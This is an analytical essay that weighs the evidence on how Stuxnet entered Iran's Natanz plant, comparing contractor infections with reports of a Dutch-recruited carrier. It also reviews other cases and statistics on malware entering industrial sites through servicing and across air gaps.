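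The logs support the first half of this argument well. The attackers started with a few specialised firms rather than releasing Stuxnet at random, and at least two of those firms had installed Siemens controllers in other plants. They infected these firms repeatedly, once within hours of finishing a new version. Neda's staff could see that a fault was spreading on USB drives, but their virus scanners found nothing.

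The claim that contractors then carried Stuxnet into Natanz is an inference. Nobody has identified a computer from the plant in the published logs. Kaspersky reports that, in the logs it collected, Stuxnet never spread beyond Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. This is only weak evidence against the contractor route, because few copies of the June 2009 version ever came to light, and staff at a secret nuclear plant had little reason to send infected files to a foreign antivirus company. The public logs might look the same even if a contractor had infected Natanz in the summer of 2009.

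Stuxnet reached the contractors between 23 June and 19 July, and its payload waited about 13 days on a controller before changing the speed of the centrifuges. It could therefore have contributed to the fall in the number of working centrifuges that inspectors recorded that August. But Zetter writes that nobody knows how long Stuxnet took to get from the contractors to its target, or whether the first losses came from the new version or were a lingering effect of the old one.

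The attackers may have had other reasons to infect these companies. Stuxnet also collected information about the Step 7 projects on infected computers, and Kaspersky believes that Foolad Technic held drawings and plans for many of Iran's largest industrial plants. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers may have wanted information from Neda too, in which case Stuxnet could have been useful without spreading beyond the company. Symantec's attack scenario also allows for a willing helper, at a contractor or inside the plant. The log entry would be the same whether the carrier was unwitting or a recruited insider.

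Contractors are still the most likely route into Natanz for the 2009 version. Its first victims were firms that could plausibly exchange files with the plant or send engineers there, and one had certainly worked there before. The attackers would have had little reason to pick four automation companies in under a month if they had a reliable way of putting the new version directly into the plant. The logs of the 2009 and 2010 versions do not show how Stuxnet 0.5, which Dutch press reports connect with a recruited technician, got in.

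### Did Stuxnet escape from Natanz?

In the best-known account, Stuxnet's worldwide spread began inside Natanz. In Sanger's 2012 article, unnamed officials say that a programming error let Stuxnet infect a computer that an engineer had attached to the centrifuges. The engineer later took this computer out of the plant and went online with it, and from there Stuxnet spread worldwide. One of the officials who briefed President Obama blamed a modification by the Israelis. In a radio interview that month, Sanger said he and his colleagues had at first assumed that the attackers released Stuxnet on the internet to get it into Natanz, but they "had it backward".

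Langner objected in 2012 that it made little technical sense for Stuxnet to break out of Natanz instead of into it, and he later pointed out that an infected controller cannot infect a laptop. That rules out an engineer's laptop catching Stuxnet from the centrifuges' controllers. But the laptop could have caught it from another Windows computer on the plant's network, and the engineer could then have carried it out.

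The logs are better evidence against the claim that Stuxnet spread from Natanz. If it had, the lists would begin with computers at the plant, but they begin at the five organisations. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from* (2014) reports that O Murchu concluded from this that all the infections had started outside Natanz. The logs cover 12,000 infections, not all 100,000 infected machines, so a separate leak from Natanz could have gone unrecorded. But the chain from Behpajooh already explains how Stuxnet reached other countries.

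The officials' dates are also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The officials place the escape in the summer of 2010, shortly after the attackers had sent a new version into Natanz, but Stuxnet had been spreading from Behpajooh since March. They also say that another version knocked out almost 1,000 centrifuges within a week of the White House meeting about the leak, but the IAEA had recorded a loss of about that size by February 2010. *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (Goodin, 2014) notes that Zetter's account conflicts with Sanger's. The logs support Zetter's account of the direction in which the worm travelled.

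Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses, so it could not spread across the open internet by itself. Schneier's *Another Stuxnet Post* quotes the software engineer Larry Constantine, who made this point against Sanger and added that the infections were clustered among companies that dealt with one another. He went too far in saying that Stuxnet was never widespread, since Symantec saw infected computers connecting from more than 155 countries.

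Langner describes how Stuxnet could have travelled so far without searching the internet for victims. A contractor who works at Natanz also works for other clients, perhaps a cement plant, and connects the same laptop there. Engineers from other firms plug their own laptops into the cement plant's network and carry Stuxnet to their clients. Eventually it reaches a firm with a private connection to a partner abroad. This connection runs over the internet but lets the computers at both ends behave as if they were on the same local network, so Stuxnet can cross a continent without anyone carrying a drive. Symantec similarly attributed the spread beyond the five organisations to their work with partner companies.

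It is less clear whether the attackers intended this spread. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws and says the attackers lost control. In 2012 Langner called the spread an unanticipated side effect of a design feature. A year later he argued instead that the attackers had clearly expected it, because Stuxnet sent the names and addresses of infected computers back to their servers. That information could also have helped them find other contractors. But they had set each infected USB drive to infect at most three computers, so they evidently wanted to limit the spread. They probably accepted that Stuxnet would infect some outsiders and misjudged how many.

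## Did a recruited technician bring in the first version?

A recruited technician probably brought in the first version, although no government has confirmed it. Three newspaper investigations, from 2012, 2019 and 2024, describe people who knowingly or unknowingly carried Stuxnet into Natanz for the attackers. The reporters relied mostly on unnamed intelligence officials, and the three accounts differ on who the carrier was, what he brought and when.

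### The three accounts

David Sanger's June 2012 article draws on eighteen months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, all of whom spoke anonymously. They told him that the United States and Israel had to rely on engineers, maintenance workers and others with physical access to the plant, "both spies and unwitting accomplices". Sanger writes that USB drives were critical for the first variants and that the attackers later developed more sophisticated methods, which he does not describe. He does not say who carried Stuxnet into the plant or when.

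His chronology doesn't fit the early version well. The officials he cites recalled tests on replica centrifuges in which the worm suddenly changed the rotors' speed, but Stuxnet 0.5 attacked valves. They also dated the decision that the worm was ready for Natanz to towards the end of President Bush's term, though the passage gives no year. But someone had already submitted a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a malware scanner by November 2007. The officials may have confused the two versions, or known only one of them well.

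*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) described a single carrier, an Iranian engineer working for the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence and security service. Huib Modderkolk also published the story in his newspaper, De Volkskrant. Four intelligence sources from the Netherlands and abroad confirmed the AIVD's part to the newspaper, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*.

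In this account the CIA and Mossad, the American and Israeli foreign intelligence services, asked the AIVD in 2004 to find a way into Natanz. The AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees, a history of completed jobs and contacts in the Iranian government. The first failed to get in because the Iranians were suspicious of how it was set up. The second, an installation company, was to supply peripheral equipment to the plant. The engineer entered several times as its mechanic and collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges. The developers used this information to adapt the malware. Around September 2007 he returned with a USB drive.

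SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* is less definite about the last step. It says the engineer either loaded the malware from the drive himself or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant. In the second case, the recruited insider would have needed someone else to carry the malware unwittingly, much as Sanger's officials described.

The reconnaissance is consistent with the code, because the developers of Stuxnet 0.5 must have had the plant's control program. But they could also have obtained that program from a contractor's computer, or through the beacon that, according to Sanger's official sources, mapped the plant.

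In January 2024 De Volkskrant identified the engineer as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, rather than an Iranian. Modderkolk had spent two more years on the story and spoken to 43 people, 19 of them from the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD (Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*). The AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005. He worked for a heavy-transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper reported that he installed a water pump at Natanz, and that the pump probably contained Stuxnet.

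The evidence for the pump is much weaker than one would expect from the number of interviews. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* attributes the pump claim to one of De Volkskrant's sources, who also recalled hearing from Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, that getting water pumps into Natanz was crucial. Hayden spoke to the newspaper but would not confirm the delivery method because it was still classified.

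| | Sanger, 2012 | Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019 | De Volkskrant, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Several people, some of them spies | An Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer |
| Cover | Not given | Mechanic for a front company | Job at a transport company in Dubai |
| Recruitment | Not given | Before the request of 2004 | 2005 |
| Means | USB drives at first | USB drive | Probably a water pump |
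| Date | First failures in 2008 | Around September 2007 | 2007 or 2008, depending on the summary |
| Sources | Unnamed officials | Four intelligence sources | 43 people |

### One carrier or two?

Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* treats the 2024 story as a correction. In 2019 the reporters believed the mole was Iranian, and De Volkskrant later identified him as van Sabben. Modderkolk worked on both investigations, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. After two more years of reporting and many more interviews, he still reported that the AIVD was involved but no longer described the mole as Iranian.

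The correction leaves some discrepancies unexplained. In the 2019 account, the AIVD had already recruited the engineer when the request came in 2004, but it is supposed to have recruited van Sabben a year later. The engineer also worked for a front company, while van Sabben worked for a real one. The National's *Engineer who helped build the Maqta Bridge*, an obituary from January 2009, describes van Sabben as a project manager who specialised in moving very large objects and travelled to Iran, among other countries, for work. He had most recently worked on footbridges for the Dubai Metro. He could plausibly have delivered equipment to a plant, but he is a less obvious choice for studying its control computers.

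The AIVD may therefore have used two people, one to study the plant and one to deliver something to it. An earlier Dutch report makes this a little more likely. Lewis (2008), in *Sabotage! Dutch-style*, quotes a story in De Telegraaf about an AIVD operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry. According to the story, the service had recently recalled "one of the agents involved" (in translation) because it expected an American drone attack within weeks. Lewis doubted that an attack was imminent but found the rest plausible. The story appeared almost two years before Stuxnet was discovered, so the discovery could not have influenced it. However, it describes sabotage involving parts for missiles and launchers, and the quoted passages do not mention Natanz.

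It is also possible that there was only one man and that the 2019 sources were mistaken about his nationality or disguised it. Van Sabben's wife had family in Iran, which would have been a reason to disguise it, but no source says that they did.

### When did he go in, and when did he die?

The National reported in its obituary that van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident near Dhaid, in the United Arab Emirates, on 16 January 2009, two weeks before his 37th birthday.

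Summaries of De Volkskrant's story differ on how long after the mission he died. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*, a reprint from NL Times, puts the mission in 2008 and the death two weeks later. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* puts the mission in 2007 and the death two years later, as does Asharq Al-Awsat. All of these outlets summarise the same investigation, so the number giving each date does not show which is right. Iran Daily's *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet*, for example, repeats much of the NL Times text and adds that the paper could not verify it.

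The 2007 date fits the malware better. Two weeks before the accident was 2 January 2009, which would have been a strange time to first deliver Stuxnet 0.5, since it was due to stop contacting its control servers nine days later. A mission in September 2007 would have come two months before the first known copy appeared on a scanning service. It would also have come sixteen months before the accident, a gap that a newspaper might loosely call two years.

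Both intervals could be right if they refer to different trips. Van Sabben's family told De Volkskrant that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, and NL Times reported that he left Iran immediately afterwards. He may have installed the equipment in 2007 and left Iran in a hurry on a later trip, shortly before he died. This is a guess, but it would explain why reporters summarising the same article gave such different figures.

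Asharq Al-Awsat adds that the effects appeared eight months after the installation and disrupted a thousand centrifuges. Eight months after September 2007 is May 2008, which matches Sanger's date for the first failures. But the loss of about 1,000 machines came between mid-2009 and early 2010, after the attackers had released a new version. The summary seems to combine the effects of two attacks.

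The circumstances of the death are also disputed. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, calls them suspicious. But NL Times reports that De Volkskrant spoke to people who had been at the scene and found nothing that pointed to foul play. An unnamed MIVD employee told De Volkskrant that van Sabben had "paid a high price", but the remark is ambiguous.

### What could a water pump carry?

Ralph Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", as SecurityWeek quotes him. A pump is a motor that moves water, and Stuxnet needed a Windows computer. Costin Raiu, a former head of research at Kaspersky, asked which version van Sabben could have delivered. Stuxnet 0.5 is the only known candidate, because the developers compiled the next version five months after he died. According to Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, De Volkskrant described the sabotage as valves closing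 at the wrong moment, which is how Stuxnet 0.5 worked.

The newspapers' account of the pump is harder to accept because Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the malware could spread through the plant's network once someone connected the pump. Even a pump with a Siemens controller could not have spread it this way, since an infected controller could not infect a workstation.

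The pump could still have been useful in several ways:

- It gave a technician a reason to enter the plant and perhaps to return for adjustments and repairs.
- A large pump may come with a control cabinet. If the cabinet included a Windows computer with Siemens's software, that computer could have carried Stuxnet.
- The supplier of a pump with its own controller might hand over a Step 7 project so that the plant's engineers could connect it to their system. An infected project on a USB drive or disc would have been an ideal carrier for this version.
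- The person who installs such equipment may bring a laptop to configure it.

No published source documents any of these for the pump at Natanz, but the wording of the summaries doesn't rule them out. Asharq Al-Awsat describes contaminated equipment that van Sabben installed on water pumps, which is different from malware inside a pump. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, says his work for the transport company let him deliver special equipment to Iran. SecurityWeek says it is unclear whether the attackers used a pump, a USB drive or both. An infected project file on a USB drive, delivered together with a pump, would answer Langner's objection and fit most of the 2024 story.

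Van Sabben may not have known what he was delivering. Intelligence employees told De Volkskrant that the Dutch services knew they were helping to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme but did not know their agent was bringing in Stuxnet. "The Americans used us," one said. If van Sabben did not know either, he was a recruited insider who knowingly worked for an intelligence service but carried the malware unwittingly, as a contractor might.

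### What has the Dutch government said?

Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government about both stories. Foreign minister Stef Blok answered in October 2019 that he could not comment on alleged Dutch involvement, because the law required him to protect the AIVD's sources. He did say, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karabulut (SP)* (2019), that the AIVD had checked Modderkolk's book before publication for state secrets and danger to individuals, and that Iran's foreign ministry had asked the Netherlands about the story orally. The Netherlands replied that the journalist was responsible for his publications.

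The check is weak evidence that the story was true. Blok did not say what the AIVD had found or whether it had asked for changes, and a service might examine a book about its operations even if it expected to find mistakes.

On 26 January 2024 interior minister Hugo de Jonge answered three more sets of questions. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024), he declined to confirm that the AIVD had taken part in sabotage in 2007, that it had known the purpose of the operation, or that it had been unaware of the computer virus. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party asked for a timeline of van Sabben's mission and whether anyone had investigated his death. De Jonge gave no timeline and did not say whether there had been an investigation.

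Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024) contains the general rule behind these refusals, which is that the government never comments on intelligence operations or on publications about them, accurate or not. Its silence is therefore not evidence for or against De Volkskrant's account. De Jonge explained that the intelligence laws of 2002 and 2017 both allowed the services to disrupt threats, including by technical means, though the government does not call this "sabotage". The services had a legal basis for such an operation in 2007, but that does not show that they carried one out.

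The CIVD, the parliamentary committee that oversees the services' secret work, went somewhat further in private. According to its *Annual report 2024* (2025), the committee requested a letter about the alleged operation and about what the committee itself had been told. It discussed the letter with the interior and defence ministers on 18 January 2024 and then "saw no reason to ask further questions".

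This does not mean the story was false. The ministers may have denied it, or they may have confirmed it and satisfied the committee with their explanation. Members cannot say which. In April 2024 the committee agreed that members must not disclose even what ministers have not told them, so no member could publicly confirm De Volkskrant's claim that the committee had known nothing.

An independent body, the CTIVD, reviews whether the services act lawfully. De Jonge said that it chooses its own investigations and that he knew of no plan to examine this case. That month, Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher at Erasmus School of Law, cautioned that the AIVD's active participation was only an assumption.

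### How both routes could be true

The recruited insider and the infected contractors belong to different years. The Dutch reports concern a delivery in 2007 or 2008, and Stuxnet 0.5 is the only version known from that period. The attackers infected the five Iranian organisations with later versions in 2009 and 2010. NL Times reports both events in this order, with a USB drive in 2007 and then updated versions released through five companies. Officials who spoke to Sanger also said that the attackers used USB drives first and other methods later.

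A change of route would also fit Langner's suspicion that the attackers had lost their earlier access by 2009. They may have lost it because van Sabben died, or because an agent was recalled in 2008. But van Sabben's death cannot have prompted the decision to retire Stuxnet 0.5, because the developers had set its expiry dates by November 2007.

The early version did not strictly need a recruited insider. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) reprints Langner's argument that contractors unknowingly carried malware past the guards, and an infected project on a contractor's laptop would have worked in 2007 too. Even the source who told De Volkskrant in 2019 about the Dutch route called it "the most important way" into Natanz, which implies that there were others. The case for a recruited insider depends on testimony, which is fairly strong on whether the AIVD was involved, weaker on whether van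 Sabben was the carrier, and very weak on the pump.

The best evidence would be an infected project file from Natanz with reliable dates. The oldest such file would support the Dutch reports if it came with equipment that van Sabben or the front company had supplied, and Langner's account if it came from an ordinary contractor. Iran could also compare the plant's visitor and delivery records with van Sabben's travel, and the AIVD's files would presumably show whom it sent and what it knew. Neither country has published such records. Old malware is still being discovered, though. SecurityWeek reported on Fast16 in April 2026, some two decades after its developers wrote it.

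## Where else has servicing let malware into a plant, and how common is it?

Malware has entered a nuclear plant through a consultant's data line, a power plant on a technician's USB drive, and chip factories inside a new machine. No evidence suggests that anyone targeted those plants. Attackers have also deliberately used servicing as a way in, by hiding malware in software that vendors offered their customers for download. Nobody knows how common this route is at isolated sites, because almost all the figures come from connected ones.

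### Three accidents

On 25 January 2003, Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It attacked Microsoft's database software SQL Server 2000. Each infected server sent small packets of data to random internet addresses, infecting any vulnerable server that received one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traced the worm's route into the plant in *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003).

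Davis-Besse was not air-gapped, because its network was linked to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear. The corporate network had a firewall, which filtered traffic from outside and blocked the kind that Slammer used. However, a consultant who supplied one of the company's applications had a dedicated line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer had infected a server at the consultant's firm, and once the consultant connected the line, the worm spread through the corporate network to the plant.

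The plant's computers began slowing down in the morning. At 4:50 p.m. the operators lost a display of the reactor's main safety readings for almost five hours, and at 5:13 p.m. they lost the plant process computer for just over six. CBS News reports that operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. Fortunately, the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its pressure vessel.

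Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned plants, in a February 2002 order, about outside connections that bypass their defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order without telling the plant's computer engineers. After the infection, the company required a record of every external connection, which suggests that nobody had kept a complete one.

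In October 2012 a power company reported a virus in its turbine controls to ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. According to ICS-CERT, an outside technician had used a USB drive to install software updates while the plant was shut down for scheduled equipment upgrades, not knowing that the drive was infected. One copy of ICS-CERT's newsletter, *ICS CERT Monitor*, identifies the virus as a variant of Mariposa, a common criminal program, while another uses only the word "crimeware". The virus affected about ten computers and delayed the restart by about three weeks.

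ICS-CERT does not explain why recovery took so long, but its account of an infection at another power plant suggests a reason. Two infected engineering workstations there had no backups, and a failed clean-up could have seriously disrupted the plant. Investigators therefore copied the disks for analysis and worked out a cleaning procedure with the control system's vendor, which would probably take longer than wiping two office computers.

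TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, brought malware into its factories in Taiwan with a new machine. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to disrupt computers and production machines there. Two days later, TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake during the installation of software for the new machine, and said the virus spread once the machine was on the company's network. TSMC did not say then where the virus came from. In its *2018 Annual Report*, it explained that the machine already contained malware, unknown to the company, and that the company's firewalls had failed to stop the virus from spreading.

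About 80 percent of the affected machines were running again by the afternoon of 5 August. TSMC at first expected the incident to reduce the quarter's revenue by about three percent, with the delayed deliveries made in the following quarter. It later recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million, or US$85 million. Neither account suggests that anyone had planted the virus to harm TSMC. The machine's supplier and TSMC's staff each missed a chance to catch it. The company has since introduced an automated system to block the installation of unprotected machines.

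### Infected updates from vendors

Between 2012 and 2014, attackers used a program called Havex to spy on energy and industrial companies. In some cases they broke into vendors of control software and hid Havex in the installers that customers downloaded. According to *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, at least three vendors' websites offered infected installers. Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* identifies the vendors as Swiss, Belgian and German. One of them, MB Connect Line, had an infected installer on its site from 16 to 23 April 2014.

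Havex contacted a server run by the attackers, which could send it more components. ICS-CERT analysed one component that searched the network for other computers and for servers using OPC, a standard that lets control software from different makers exchange data. The component recorded the servers' names, software versions and the labels of the data they handled. It had no function for changing what the equipment did, but in tests it sometimes crashed several common OPC programs.

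An American indictment from August 2021 charges three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over the campaign. Prosecutors allege that the officers wanted lasting access to energy companies, which would have let Russia damage systems when it chose. They also allege that the campaign infected more than 17,000 devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. That total includes devices infected through deceptive e-mails and compromised websites, so it does not show how many customers caught Havex from a vendor's update.

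Havex was poorly suited to an air-gapped plant. Someone could have carried in an infected installer, but Havex could not have fetched its other components or sent back what it found. To do damage there, the attackers would have had to build the whole payload into the installer, much as Stuxnet's developers put everything into one worm.

### Triton and the fault that nobody recognised as an attack

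The attackers who broke into Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, got in remotely through a badly configured firewall and reached the engineering workstations, according to E&E News. They did not need a technician to get in, but the case is relevant to servicing because of an equipment check two months before anyone discovered them.

Their malware, known as Triton, targeted Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. These controllers monitor the plant and shut it down when conditions become dangerous, but they do not run it. According to the indictment of a Russian programmer in the case, the attackers designed Triton to disable this protection while everything appeared normal. A fault in their attack instead caused the controllers to trigger two emergency shutdowns, presumably the ones in June and August 2017.

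The June shutdown came on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were at work. There was no obvious cause, and the accounts differ on how Schneider investigated it:

- Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response in August, said that the plant called Schneider in. He said the company collected logs and diagnostic data, checked the mechanics, and decided after further study in its own laboratory that the problem was mechanical. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports his talk.
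- Schneider told Dark Reading that it had not been on site. In its account, the plant took one system offline, removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting their power had erased their memory, so Schneider could only test whether they worked. It found no fault and returned them.
- E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests on site and then took the controller back to the laboratory, which supports Gutmanis on the visit.

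In all three accounts, the plant resumed work with the attackers still in its network. Gutmanis called the June investigation "insufficient" and said that the attackers ran programs several more times before August. His criticism is fair if Schneider had the logs. If Schneider is right that the evidence had disappeared before its engineers saw the parts, the mistake was to treat a laboratory test of the processors as an investigation of the shutdown, since a controller that has run an attacker's code can still pass every hardware test.

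The second shutdown came on 4 August, according to E&E News and Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, though Dark Reading gives 7 August. It involved six controllers. This time engineers also examined the network and found unexpected traffic between the office computers and the engineering workstations. At first nobody could rule out a malicious insider. The plant stayed down for more than a week. Gutmanis said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

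A maintenance habit did help the attackers, who could overwrite only controllers that someone had left in "program" mode, the setting engineers use to load changes. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) also reports Gutmanis's view that a better investigation in June could have prevented the August shutdown. People had looked for a broken machine rather than an intruder, as they had at Natanz.

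### Accidents and attacks compared

| Case | Route in | Deliberate? | Outside connection | First sign | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Consultant's data line | No | Yes | Slow computers | Two monitoring systems down for about five and six hours |
| Turbine controls, 2012 | Technician's USB drive | No | Not stated | Not stated | Restart delayed about three weeks |
| Havex, 2012–14 | Vendors' downloads, e-mails, websites | Yes | Yes | Reports by security companies | Spying |
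| Triton, 2017 | Remote break-in | Yes | Yes | Unexplained shutdown | Two emergency shutdowns |
| TSMC, 2018 | New machine | Apparently not | Not stated | Malfunctioning machines | US$85 million |

None of these accounts describes a system that was definitely air-gapped, though the turbine controls may have been; ICS-CERT does not say. The cases are therefore evidence that servicing can get malware past a firewall, but only some bear directly on air gaps. The technician's drive and TSMC's machine would have been just as dangerous at a site with no outside connection, since people brought the malware in by hand, but the consultant's line would not have existed at such a site.

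The accidents show how easily malware can get in, since nobody planned them. They are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do once inside. Mariposa could disable the Windows computers that ran a turbine's controls, but damaging the turbine itself would have required a payload written for that equipment, as Stuxnet's was for the equipment at Natanz.

Ordinary malware is also easier to notice than malware built for one target. Slammer overloaded a network within hours, and TSMC's machines began to malfunction the same evening the virus broke out. Stuxnet 0.5 could wait more than a month before it interfered with any valves. Judging the danger from accidents alone would therefore overstate how quickly an infection like the one at Natanz is noticed.

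It is not always clear whether an infection was an accident. The power plant whose workstations had no backups discovered its malware after an employee asked the IT staff to look at a USB drive that was working unreliably. He used the drive to back up the control system's settings. Up-to-date antivirus software found three infections on it, one of them linked to known sophisticated malware. ICS-CERT found signs of that malware on both engineering workstations but not on the plant's eleven operator stations. It did not publish the malware's name or explain how it had reached the drive, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had targeted the plant.

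### How often does malware arrive by each route?

Kaspersky ICS CERT's quarterly report, *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026), covers Windows computers in industrial systems, including engineering workstations and operator displays. Kaspersky's software blocked at least one threat on 19.15 percent of these computers between April and June 2026. Threats from the internet appeared on 7.61 percent, from e-mail on 2.84 percent and from removable media on only 0.24 percent.

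A computer in this sample was therefore about thirty times as likely to encounter a threat from the internet as from a USB drive. The figure for removable media was the lowest in the period under review. It was higher in the electric power industry, at 0.43 percent, and reached 1.11 percent across all industries in Africa. Most of the worms and viruses on these drives were either variants of programs from around 2010 or newer ones that use the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

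The sources of many threats are unknown. The percentages for internet, e-mail, removable media and shared network folders add up to less than 11%, while the total is 19%. Kaspersky says its software cannot always identify a threat's source, so some of the remaining cases may also have arrived on removable drives.

Removable media play a much larger role in surveys. In a 2022 survey that Security Magazine reported on, 10.5 percent of respondents had experienced a breach in the previous year. The most common way in was the organisation's ordinary office systems, at 41 percent, followed by removable media at 37 percent. Engineering workstations were an early point of infection in 35 percent of the breaches. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

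The survey's 37 percent and Kaspersky's 0.24 percent are compatible because the first is a share of breaches and the second is a share of all computers, most of which encountered no threats. Kaspersky's figure also includes threats that its software stopped, and it leaves out computers without such protection, where a USB drive does the most damage. The four years between the two figures may also explain some of the difference.

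Newer surveys put more emphasis on remote access. In a survey by SANS (2025), an American security training organisation, 22 percent of respondents had experienced an incident in the past year. Forty percent of the incidents disrupted operations, and almost 20 percent took more than a month to fix. Half began with unauthorised access from outside, a category broader than remote access by vendors, since it presumably includes attackers who log in with an employee's stolen password. Fewer than 15 percent of organisations had advanced controls such as recording remote sessions or approving them in real time.

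None of these figures covers contractors' laptops separately. The closest substitute is Kaspersky's category for firms that design and integrate control systems, since these firms do much of the contract work in other companies' plants. In South Asia, Kaspersky blocked internet threats on 12.16 percent of these firms' computers, compared with 10.35 percent for the region as a whole. SANS also lists engineering firms, system integrators and vendors among the organisations that attackers increasingly target. Both findings suggest that a contractor's laptop is at least as exposed as a customer's computers, although a regional percentage doesn't measure how often contractors' laptops infect plants.

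### What is different about an isolated site?

Disconnecting a plant from the internet removes the two largest sources of malware in Kaspersky's figures. Of the two that remain, removable media are about ten times as common as shared network folders, which only spread malware between computers already on the same network. Malware can then enter from outside only on drives and laptops, in new equipment, or with a person who intends harm. Servicing involves all of these, so it probably becomes the main route, even though it barely appears in the overall statistics.

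Isolating a site raises the share of infections that arrive through servicing, but it doesn't put more malware on technicians' drives, and the site probably encounters far fewer threats in total. The remaining threats can be more harmful, though, because updates are carried in by hand or not installed at all. The fifteen-year-old worms that Kaspersky still finds on USB drives would achieve little on a current version of Windows, but could do real harm on a control computer that still runs its original software.

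Kaspersky's figures cannot provide a rate for isolated sites, because the company collects them over the internet from customers who agree to share data, which excludes air-gapped computers. Even a large study of connected plants would not provide that rate, because people may handle drives and laptops quite differently at a site where these are the only way to move a file.

Some sites are also less isolated than their owners believe. In 2012 two researchers used a search engine for internet-connected devices to compile about 460,000 addresses that seemed to belong to control systems. ICS-CERT narrowed the American entries to about 7,200 devices that appeared to be directly related to control systems. It urged operators to check their equipment whether or not they thought it was connected. A forgotten maintenance line like the one at Davis-Besse would connect a site its owners thought was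 isolated, and the figures on remote access would apply to that site too.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known sets of malware designed for air-gapped networks. It counted only malware that could covertly pass information between the isolated system and the attacker without a network connection. Mariposa on a technician's drive would not qualify, even if the turbine controls were air-gapped, because nobody designed it to send information back out.

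All 17 sets of malware used USB drives to move data, and all attacked Windows computers. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or AutoRun, two Windows features that Stuxnet also exploited. About half could only send information out, so the attackers could not send them new instructions. ESET says every set was built for espionage, although it also mentions sabotage functions in at least one.

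Most of the sets rely on an unwitting carrier. Malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself onto any USB drive that someone plugs in, and the drive can later bring stolen files back from the isolated network. A rarer type uses no internet-connected computer, and ESET infers that a helper on site prepares the drive, runs the malware and retrieves the data. This pattern supports Langner's view that unwitting carriers are much more common than malicious insiders, at least among the cases researchers have found.

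In 2008 a USB drive carried Agent.BTZ, one of the 17, into US military networks, including classified ones. Some researchers attribute the malware to Turla, an espionage group linked to Russia, but ESET notes that others are not convinced.

Researchers have reported more cases since 2021. A group called GoldenJackal reached the isolated systems of a European government, according to CPO Magazine. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by the North Korean group APT37, and named it Ruby Jumper. The attackers used six tools, five of them previously unknown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*. SecurityWeek reports that one tool replaced the files on a USB drive with shortcuts that ran malware when a user tried to open them, while another carried commands in and stolen data out. Ruby Jumper was a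 spying campaign, like those ESET studied, and used shortcut files in much the same way.

These cases are good evidence that USB drives remain the usual way across an air gap, but weaker evidence about servicing, because an official carrying documents between two offices can spread this malware just as well as an engineer carrying a software update. ESET found no publicly analysed attack that used the more exotic methods university researchers have demonstrated for sending data out of isolated computers, and it argues that defenders should deal with USB drives first.

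### Which cases never become public?

Security companies learn about new malware mostly from reports that their software sends back from customers' computers. ESET notes that isolated systems send no such reports, and that several of the 17 sets were active for years before anyone exposed them. Three are known only from Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, and ESET has not found a copy of any of them in use. Since nearly a fifth of the list is known only from one leak, there are probably others that nobody outside the responsible agencies has heard of.

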